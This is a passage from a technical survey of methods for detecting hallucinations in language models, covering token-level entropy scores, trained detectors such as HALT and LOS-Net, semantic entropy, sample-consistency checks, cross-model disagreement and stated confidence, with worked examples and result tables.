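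Entropy depends on the whole distribution, not on the token the model picks. If the model had picked "hold" instead of "raise", the entropy would still be 0.90, but the minimum probability would be at most 0.1.

The sampling temperature usually doesn't affect these scores. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, note that OpenAI's API and the open-source server vLLM typically compute log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the user chose for the answer.

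### What a top-20 list leaves out

The exact entropy needs the probability of every token, but APIs that return log-probabilities list at most about 20 candidates. Moslonka and colleagues give an upper bound on the entropy this leaves out. If the list has $K$ of $N$ possible tokens and the missing ones have a total probability of $Q$, the missing entropy is largest when they share $Q$ equally:

$$\Delta H_{\max} = Q\,\bigl[\ln(N-K) - \ln Q\bigr]$$

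If a top-20 list holds 98% of the probability in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the missing tail can add at most 0.02 × (11.51 + 3.91), or about 0.31 nats, to the entropy. That is a third of the entropy in the Bank of Canada example. If the server samples only from the 50 most likely tokens, at most 30 tokens are missing from the list, and the bound drops to 0.15 nats.

The loss is usually much smaller. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that the ten most likely candidates typically left out less than 0.01% of the probability. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) found that top-20 lists from 12 models held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability.

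These figures hide differences between tokens. When the next word is easy to predict, a model puts almost all the probability on one or two candidates, but for a surname it can't reliably predict, it may spread the probability over hundreds. The list is therefore likely to be least complete where the entropy matters most. Many detectors also rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 1, which hides how much probability the list leaves out. Twenty candidates with a probability of 0.01 each cover only a fifth of the distribution, but they get the same rescaled entropy as twenty with 0.05 each, which cover all of it.

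### Why averages miss false claims

Suppose a model produces two answers of 100 tokens each. The first is false because it contains a fabricated surname, a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.05. Every other token has a probability of 0.9. The second answer is correct, but at ten places the model splits its probability between two synonyms, so the chosen one has 0.5. The other 90 tokens have 0.9. The perplexity is 1.14 for the false answer and 1.18 for the correct one, so a detector based on perplexity would rate the correct answer as more likely to be a hallucination.

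If a model is uncertain about a surname in a 100-token answer, averaging uncertainty over the whole answer can hide the problem because the other 99 tokens are ordinary. The average also doesn't distinguish uncertainty between synonyms such as "raise" and "increase" from uncertainty between two people's names.

The minimum probability ranks these two answers correctly, but a single unusual word can lower it even when the answer is correct. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean and the minimum probability on three question sets with two models. The mean had the higher AUROC in all six cases, by between 0.01 and 0.16.

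The signal is also diluted within a single false name. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) computed token probabilities for four open-weight models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The entropy of a passage's first hallucinated token distinguished it from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, every score tested had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5. Half of the passages were longer than about six to eight tokens, so most hallucinated tokens look much like correct ones.

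A model's confidence in each token depends on the tokens before it, so average confidence tends to rise with the length of a name, even a wrong one. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked to explain Obama and answers about Harry Potter. The model's confidence is near zero up to "Harry Potter" but close to its maximum from "philosopher" on, because the earlier words make the rest of the title predictable.

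### The first token of a short answer

For short factual answers, a detector can avoid the average altogether. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only the first token with content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 likeliest candidates at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, compute the entropy $H$ and turn it into a confidence score:

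$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. An entropy of 0.90 gives a score of about 0.8.

Gabriel and Wang tested the score with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Its AUROC averaged 0.820, compared with 0.793 for measuring agreement in meaning among repeated answers, which took eleven answers per question instead of one. The difference was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, so it is safer to call the methods equally good. Combining them raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly detect the same uncertainty.

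Results were better on PopQA (0.875) than on TriviaQA (0.764). The models answered at most 27% of the PopQA questions correctly, so many of their errors were probably guesses, which are the easiest errors to detect with an uncertainty score.

Orgad and colleagues found that probes worked best at the last token of the exact answer. The two results are compatible because the hidden state at the last token can contain information about the complete name, while the probability of that token mostly reflects how predictable the end of the name is.

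The method is limited in practice because commercial APIs don't return 100 candidates, and Gabriel and Wang did not test shorter lists. A long answer contains many names and dates, so a detector would also have to find where each one starts before applying the method.

### Using the spread of entropies

Another option is to combine the average with the highest value. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, collect the token entropies from answers known to be correct. They then define $\hat{F}_0(h)$ as the share of those tokens with an entropy of $h$ or less. A new answer with mean entropy $\bar{h}$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$ gets the Calibrated Entropy Score:

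$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{h})\cdot\hat{F}_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the mean is higher than 70% of the reference values and the maximum is higher than 99%, the score is 0.83.

Villani and colleagues tested six open-weight models and four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, on eight question sets. The score did best among the methods that need only one answer and no access to the model's internals. After removing the difference in averages, they found that the entropies of correct and hallucinated answers still had different distributions, so using only the mean discards useful information.

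They prove that detection becomes nearly certain as answers get longer, but the proof assumes that token entropies are independent of each other and that hallucinations have higher entropy. The results from Snel and Oh cast doubt on the first assumption, and confident errors violate the second. The highest token entropy in an answer also becomes less informative as the answer gets longer. Under the same independence assumption, the highest of 99 entropies in a correct answer would on average exceed 99% of the reference values, so a high maximum is normal in a long answer.

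Moslonka and colleagues use labeled data to learn how much weight to give the average and the maximum. For each token in an answer, their detector ranks the candidates from most to least likely and computes how much each rank contributes to the entropy. It then takes each rank's average and highest contribution across the answer's tokens and fits a logistic regression to answers marked right or wrong. With ten candidates per token, the detector has only 21 parameters, so a few hundred to a few thousand labeled answers are enough to train it.

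### HALT

HALT also learns from labeled answers, but it keeps the order of the tokens by treating their log-probabilities as a time series. It can therefore use the difference between an answer with a brief spike in entropy at a name and one that is uncertain throughout, even if both have the same average and maximum entropy.

For each token, HALT uses 25 numbers. Twenty are log-probabilities: that of the token in the answer and those of its 19 likeliest rivals. The other five are

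- the average of the 20 log-probabilities
- the rank of the answer's token among the candidates
- the entropy of the rescaled list
- the entropy of the list without the answer's token
- the change since the previous token in how uncertain the choice was, measured as the entropy of "this token" against "any other".

Excluding "raise" and rescaling the probabilities of the alternatives, "cut" and "hold", gives 0.75 and 0.25, with an entropy of 0.56. The entropy of "raise" against all other tokens combined is 0.67. For the next word, "interest", which has a probability of 0.95, the entropy calculated this second way is 0.20, a change of −0.47 from "raise".

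A small network first converts the 25 numbers into 128, which go to a bidirectional gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes a sequence one step at a time while keeping a running summary. One half runs forward through the answer and the other backward, so the output for each token can reflect later tokens. HALT then averages only the 15% of positions with the strongest output, which reduces the dilution described above, and converts that average into a probability of hallucination. The detector has about 5 million parameters, and training takes 10 to 25 minutes on one GPU.

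Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labeled responses from chat, question answering, summarization and data-to-text tasks. They tested it on those four kinds of task and six others, including math, code and logic puzzles. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct responses, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 score of a class is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the detector's labels for that class that are right and $R$ is the share of the class it finds.

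| Detector | All test responses | Average of the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 34.0 | 34.1 |
| Change in uncertainty since the previous token | 48.0 | 43.4 |
| Classifier trained on the text alone | 61.9 | 55.9 |
| HALT with Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.7 | 55.6 |
| HALT with Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 63.0 |

The gap between 67.0 and 34.0 makes perplexity look less informative than it is. A detector that puts every response in the same class scores about 33, and random labels in the right proportions score about 51. Perplexity scored below random because a single cutoff for all ten tasks put nearly everything in one class. On RAGTruth, HALT's macro-F1 was 65.7 and perplexity's was 26.0, but their AUROCs, which don't depend on a cutoff, were 0.707 and 0.630.

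A more useful comparison is with the classifier trained on text alone, a version of ModernBERT (about 150 million parameters) fine-tuned on the same responses as HALT. HALT with Llama did better on all ten tasks, for example by 0.2 points on chat and 33.7 on algorithmic puzzles. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities contain information the text does not. Their results with Qwen weaken that conclusion, because HALT was only 0.8 points ahead overall and did worse than the text classifier on four of the six tasks left out of training. The advantage therefore depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, and possibly on HALT's settings, which the researchers tuned for Llama.

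The order of the tokens mattered. With Llama's log-probabilities, the best classifier that used only summary statistics scored 43.0, a GRU that ran only forward scored 60.0, and the full version of HALT scored 67.0. The number of log-probabilities per token mattered less. HALT scored 59.3 with one, 65.8 with ten and 67.0 with twenty.

HALT does not transfer well between models. The detector trained on Llama's log-probabilities scored 67.0 on Llama's but only 54.0 on Qwen's. The one trained on Qwen's scored 62.7 on Qwen's but only 51 on Llama's, about the level of random labels. Each model needs its own detector because models differ in how confident they usually are.

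These main results also come from teacher forcing. The responses came from many sources, and Shapiro and colleagues fed them to Llama or Qwen to get log-probabilities. The scores therefore show how well a model's probabilities reveal errors in text from another source, rather than in text it generated. In a smaller test on answers that Llama wrote itself, HALT's AUROC ranged from 0.59 on news summaries to 0.90 on SQuAD.

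### LOS-Net

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' detector, LOS-Net, uses longer lists and different training data. They start by observing that the chosen token's probability doesn't show how the rest is distributed among other tokens. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, one other token may have the remaining 0.5, or fifty others may have 0.01 each. The chosen token's log-probability is the same in both cases, but the entropy is 0.69 in the first and 2.65 in the second.

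For each token, LOS-Net takes the 1,000 highest probabilities in order, plus the probability and rank of the token in the answer. A transformer with about 1 million parameters turns this sequence into a score. Such a network can provably approximate the mean, minimum and maximum probability as closely as desired, so it can learn to use one of them if that works best.

The table gives AUROC values for three tasks: answering HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts; classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative; and answering questions about film roles. The "chosen tokens" column is for a similar trained network that receives only the probabilities and ranks of the tokens in the answer.

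| Model and questions | Mean probability | Chosen tokens | LOS-Net | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, IMDB | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, film roles | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B, IMDB | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, film roles | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

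Adding the other candidates' probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06, and much of the remaining gain came from training on labeled answers. The largest gains were on IMDB, where an error means misclassifying a review rather than fabricating a fact. On the two factual sets, LOS-Net performed about as well as the probe in three cases and clearly worse in one.

Without retraining, LOS-Net did not beat simple probability scores on a new question set or a new model. After further training on labeled answers from the new setting, it beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 cases for new models and 15 of 18 for new question sets. On HotpotQA with Mistral, reducing the candidates per token from 1,000 to ten lowered its AUROC only from 0.729 to 0.718.

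In comparisons between LOS-Net and HALT, the detector with the more suitable training data scored higher. Shapiro and colleagues retrained LOS-Net on their own collection with 20 log-probabilities per token, and it scored 61.3, while HALT scored 67.0. On HotpotQA and the film-role questions, they report AUROC values of 0.69 and 0.77 for a LOS-Net trained on those questions, and 0.65 and 0.66 for HALT, which was not trained on them.

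Token probabilities can still miss confident errors, as Pawar, Ramanayake and Kemal note in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026).

### How post-training changes probabilities

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then post-train it to follow instructions, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Post-training can change how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

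Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. Suppose one of two possible answers is right 60% of the time, and the model gives it a probability of 0.7. The average cross-entropy loss, which base training minimizes, is 0.696, and it would fall to 0.673 if the model lowered the probability to 0.6. Base training therefore pushes confidence toward accuracy. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.54 at a probability of 0.7 and rises to 0.60 at a probability of 1, so the best strategy is to always give the more likely answer, with complete confidence.

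A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B supports this explanation. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, with the same kind of loss as base training, were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Post-training may also make a model more sensitive to phrasing. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Rewording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's answers than in the base version's, so a probability from a single prompt is weaker evidence of what the chat version has learned.

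A detector can still rank answers well when the model is overconfident. The three models that Gabriel and Wang tested were all instruction-tuned, and the first-token score still reached 0.820. But a user can't treat a probability of 0.9 from such a model as a 90% chance of being right without first calibrating the model's probabilities on labeled answers.

### How reasoning changes the signal

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, makes models more accurate but makes their remaining errors harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* measured this on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the answer options. The tests included science questions from ARC-Challenge and a DeepSeek model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model.

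| Model and questions | Accuracy | Change in entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | −72% | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | −49% | 0.798 → 0.747 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | −54% | 0.800 → 0.761 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | −93% | 0.782 → 0.702 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | −93% | 0.731 → 0.683 |
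| DeepSeek R1 8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | −87% | 0.718 → 0.642 |

Reasoning is still worth using because it reduces errors. On ARC-Challenge, it cut Llama's error rate from 9.5% to 2.3%, and a detector would have to catch three quarters of the errors in the direct answers to match that. Part of the drop in AUROC may also have a harmless cause, since reasoning corrects the easy mistakes and the ones that remain were probably harder to detect from the start. But the models also became more confident in their wrong answers, assigning them probabilities about as high as they assigned to answers overall.

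The evidence on free-form answers is mixed. Across 768 combinations of model, dataset, prompt, detector and marking method, the AUROC fell with reasoning in 440, or 57%. For perplexity, the result depended heavily on the marking method. The AUROC fell in 41 of 48 cases when answers were marked by matching their wording to a reference, but in only 23 when they were marked by comparing their meaning. Reasoning changes how a model phrases its answers, so some of the apparent loss may come from the marking.

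Nakkiran and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect. On math problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. The most common of 50 answers was almost always right on GSM8K, but its share of the 50 was much lower than its accuracy. The two studies measured different probabilities. The multiple-choice study computed the probability of the answer after one chain of reasoning, while Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often many separate chains led to each answer.

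Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning texts conclude that the Bank of Canada will raise its rate and 40% conclude that it will cut. If the model then states whichever conclusion it reached with a probability of 0.99, the entropy at the answer token is only 0.06 nats, while the entropy of the answers across many samples is 0.67 nats. Most of the uncertainty is in which reasoning text the model generates, so a detector that uses only the final answer's token probabilities will miss it.

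## Repeated sampling and stated confidence

Repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty about which conclusion a model's reasoning will reach, because the model reasons from scratch for each sample. Text-only access is enough to collect the answers. The main difficulty is comparing them, since a model can phrase the same claim in many ways.

### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on "confabulations", errors that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the correct protein variant in one answer and a different one in the next. The method has three steps.

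1. The detector samples several answers to the question, normally ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. It groups answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too. The question counts as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can match. A language model judges entailment, and the detector compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group.
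3. It computes the entropy over the groups.

The count-only version uses the share of the $M$ answers that fall into each group $c$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\ln P(c), \qquad P(c) = \frac{M_c}{M}$$

Suppose ten answers about the Bank of Canada come in four wordings. "It will raise rates" appears four times, "An increase" three times, "It will cut rates" twice and "A reduction" once. The entropy over the wordings is 1.28 nats. Seven answers predict a rise and three predict a cut, so the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. If all four wordings had meant "raise", the semantic entropy would be 0, while the entropy over the wordings would still be 1.28 nats.

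The probability-weighted version adds up the model's probabilities for the wordings in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. It uses the exponential of each wording's mean log-probability to avoid penalizing long answers. If these values are 0.30 and 0.10 for the two "raise" wordings and 0.08 and 0.02 for the two "cut" wordings, the groups get 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.50. This version requires each answer's token log-probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the count-only version, which doesn't require them, performed about as well.

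Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so in the example the score is 0.61 whether the user received "raise" or "cut". *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes this as a general limit of consistency checks, along with their failure on questions with several valid answers. A detector can avoid the first problem by comparing the answer the user received with the samples. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe several such scores, including the share of samples that match the answer exactly. If the detector counted matches in meaning instead, "raise" would get 0.7 and "cut" 0.3.

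### The original results and later tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, without supplying passages containing the answers. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. Results were similar across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

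Samples of a long answer are hard to compare directly, because one biography may cover the person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a language model to split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the detector averaged the semantic entropy over the questions for each claim. On 150 claims, this method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

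Grouping can fail even on short answers. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the detector counted two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

Later studies found much lower scores. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy with Mistral 7B on seven pooled question sets. These questions were harder for any sampling method, because some allowed only "yes" or "no" and others were unanswerable. Mistral made up answers to the unanswerable ones without any sign of uncertainty. The labels were also rough, because an answer counted as correct if its embedding, a vector that represents a text's meaning, was close enough to that of a reference answer.

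Pawar and colleagues tested newer models, and standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on GPT-5.4. The samples often formed a single group, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the question set.

The low scores are partly due to the grouping method. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of testing entailment, and two answers that differ only in a digit can have very similar embeddings. They also tried a graded version, von Neumann entropy, which skips the grouping. They put the similarities between all pairs of answers in a matrix, scaled it so that its diagonal added up to 1, and took the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and the entropy is 0.20. Grouping with a cutoff of 0.85 would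 put both answers in one group and give an entropy of 0. On GPT-5.4's summaries of financial texts, the graded version raised the AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750, so the samples contained differences that the grouping had removed.

### Combining samples with token probabilities

When the API returns log-probabilities, a detector can use them for every sample. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score adds two measures of uncertainty, while CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies two:

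$$U_{\text{TopK}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \mathrm{Var}(\bar{\ell}_1,\dots,\bar{\ell}_N), \qquad U_{\text{CoCoA}} = u(y^*)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1 - s(y^*, y_i)\bigr]$$

In TopK, $H_i$ is the average token entropy of sample $i$ and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is its mean log-probability. In CoCoA, $y^*$ is the answer under test, $u(y^*)$ is its negative log-probability, and $s$ is its similarity to sample $y_i$. The answer "raise interest rates" has a log-probability of −0.57, so if its average similarity to the samples is 0.7, CoCoA gives 0.57 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.17. If every sample is identical to the answer, CoCoA gives 0 even if the tokens were very improbable. TopK can still detect uncertainty in that case because it adds its two parts.

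The table gives the AUROC for GPT-5.4. The CoCoA column uses the version in the formula.

| Questions | Standard semantic entropy | Graded entropy | TopK | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law (AA-Omniscience) | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 |
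| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 |
| Handwritten bank checks | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 |

TopK had the highest score on four of the six sets, even though GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token. With one candidate, $H_i$ is zero, so TopK used only the variance between samples. Each set had at most 200 questions, and the best method's confidence interval always overlapped with at least one other method's. Across four models, a classifier trained on both kinds of signal led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. The classifier needs labeled answers from the same kind of task.

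These combinations cannot be used with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.6 Flash, which return no log-probabilities. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) needs only text. It combines several scores from 20 samples while limiting false alarms. Each score is compared with its values on questions the model answers reliably. If 3 of 199 such questions have a score at least as high, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(1 + 199) = 0.02. With four scores and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the detector flags a question if the lowest p-value is at most about 0.012, or the second lowest is at most about 0.024, and so on. The limit holds only if new questions resemble those used for the comparison.

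### Checking each sentence against other samples

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, looks for errors in individual sentences. It samples $N$ further responses to the same prompt and gives sentence $i$ the score

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^{\,n}$$

where $x_i^{\,n}$ is near 0 if sample $n$ supports the sentence and near 1 if it does not. If a biography contains the sentence "She was born in Vienna" and six of ten new biographies name another city, the score is 0.6. One version gets $x_i^{\,n}$ from a model trained to recognize contradictions, and another asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. Simpler versions compare the wording. A sample that doesn't mention the birthplace is weak evidence either way, so the score also depends on which facts the model chooses to include.

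The versions that need the least compute only count words. *SelfCheck-Eval* pools the samples with the response under test and estimates each token's probability as its count plus 1, divided by the total number of tokens plus the vocabulary size. In a pool of 200 tokens and 60 different words, a city that appears nine times gets 10/260, or about 0.04, and one that appears only once, in the response under test, gets 2/260, or about 0.008. The method also adds up the probabilities of words with nearly the same meaning, but it cannot detect when a common word appears in a false sentence.

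Entropy applied to individual claims can fail to distinguish claims the samples support from claims they contradict. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 samples by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, then computes the entropy over these three groups. If all 25 contradict the claim, the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 supported it. SelfCheckGPT's average would be close to 1 for the contradicted claim and close to 0 for the supported one.

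Bera and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.579 for their best combination of SelfCheckGPT-style scores, close to the 0.595 they measured for semantic entropy. A classifier that combined 31 features reached 0.812 on the pooled questions, but no more than 0.751 on any question set tested separately. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 27% to 85% between sets, so the pooled score may partly reflect the classifier recognizing which set a question came from.

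### Disagreement between different vendors' models

Better formulas for comparing repeated samples from one model may improve detection only a little. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on labeled examples to estimate how well any detector could do using the entailment scores between samples. The best existing formulas came close to this estimated limit for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral models. Adding samples from a second model raised the limit, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

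Xue and colleagues then built a two-stage detector to limit computation. It accepts an answer if the generator's own samples agree closely, flags it if they disagree strongly, and sends only the cases in between to a second model, the verifier. With Llama 3 70B as verifier, the maximum gain in AUROC over the generator's samples alone averaged 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the question set. Keeping 95% of that gain still required sending 72% to 87% of questions to the verifier.

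The first stage also accepts any false answer that the generator repeats consistently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that these are the cases where a second opinion helps most. Among the 5% of answers with the most consistent samples, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. They compute three quantities from the average similarity $s$ between answers:

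$$\mathrm{AU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{self}}, \qquad \mathrm{TU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \mathrm{TU} - \mathrm{AU}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{self}}$ is the average similarity among the generator's own answers, and $\bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$ is the average similarity between those answers and the answers of a group of models. AU, TU and EU stand for aleatoric, total and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a generator always gives the same answer, and only one of four other models agrees. If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, AU is 0, but TU and EU are both 0.75.

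Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The mixed sample had the higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, with gains of up to 0.15 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The method works best when a question has one correct answer. Models can write very different but correct summaries of a news article, and the score would count those differences as uncertainty. As with ensembles, models trained on similar data may also make the same error.

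### Asking the model for its confidence

A model can state its confidence in the same response as its answer, so this method needs no extra samples. Early results were poor. When Bouchard and Chauhan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro in a separate request whether its answers to simple math problems were correct, its judgments had an AUROC of at most 0.51, while semantic entropy over 16 answers reached 0.88.

Some newer models do much better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a stated confidence of 90% is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options and always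 stating 25% gives a score of 0.1875.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of questions correctly, and would have had a Brier score of 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was 0.103, which shows that it was usually more confident when it was right.

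Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy, Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 29 points above. In Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% on a set of questions about charts and answered 97.1% correctly. On questions about financial documents, it was right 82.9% of the time when it had only the relevant files and 78.9% when they were mixed with others. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. A model whose stated confidence barely changes can look well calibrated on easy questions, but its confidence does little to identify the wrong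 answers.

Even on very hard problems, a model's stated confidence can help predict whether it will succeed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit excluded 13, and the model tried the other 87. Its stated probabilities distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.714. Leaving out conjectures below 50% probably lowered this figure, because it removed the cases the model considered hardest.

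Models can also state their confidence when they judge whether a text is faithful to its source. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that verdicts from newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models agree more closely with the models' stated confidence than verdicts from older ones did. This makes the confidence easier to interpret, but a verdict that agrees with the stated confidence can still be wrong.

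### Agreement between reasoning and answer

RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), a method from 2025, applies repeated sampling to reasoning models. It reduces each sampled reasoning text to its essential steps, then measures how well the texts agree with each other, how much the answers vary, whether each text supports its answer, and whether the reasoning is coherent. If five samples all answer "raise" but rely on contradictory inflation forecasts, their semantic entropy is 0, but RACE can still detect the disagreement.

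RACE needs the full reasoning text, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly withhold. A user can ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation is new text and may differ from the hidden reasoning that led to the answer. Open-weight reasoning models produce the full text on the user's computer, so RACE works on them without a provider's permission.

Bera and colleagues use a simpler check that needs no hidden text. They ask the model for a direct answer, ask the same question again with an instruction to reason step by step, and compare the embeddings of the two responses. Removing this and two other features lowered their detector's AUROC only from 0.785 to 0.779. The check also can't reliably compare answers with and without reasoning on GPT-6 Astra, because that model has no setting to turn reasoning off and may use hidden reasoning for both responses.

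### Calls, latency and control

The table shows the extra work needed to check one answer.

| Method | Extra generations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in the same response | 0 | none |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 10 | 18 to 90 entailment checks |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples, 20 sentences | 10 | 200 sentence checks |
| Semantic entropy for a biography with seven claims | at least 21, plus calls to extract claims and write questions | entailment checks for every question |

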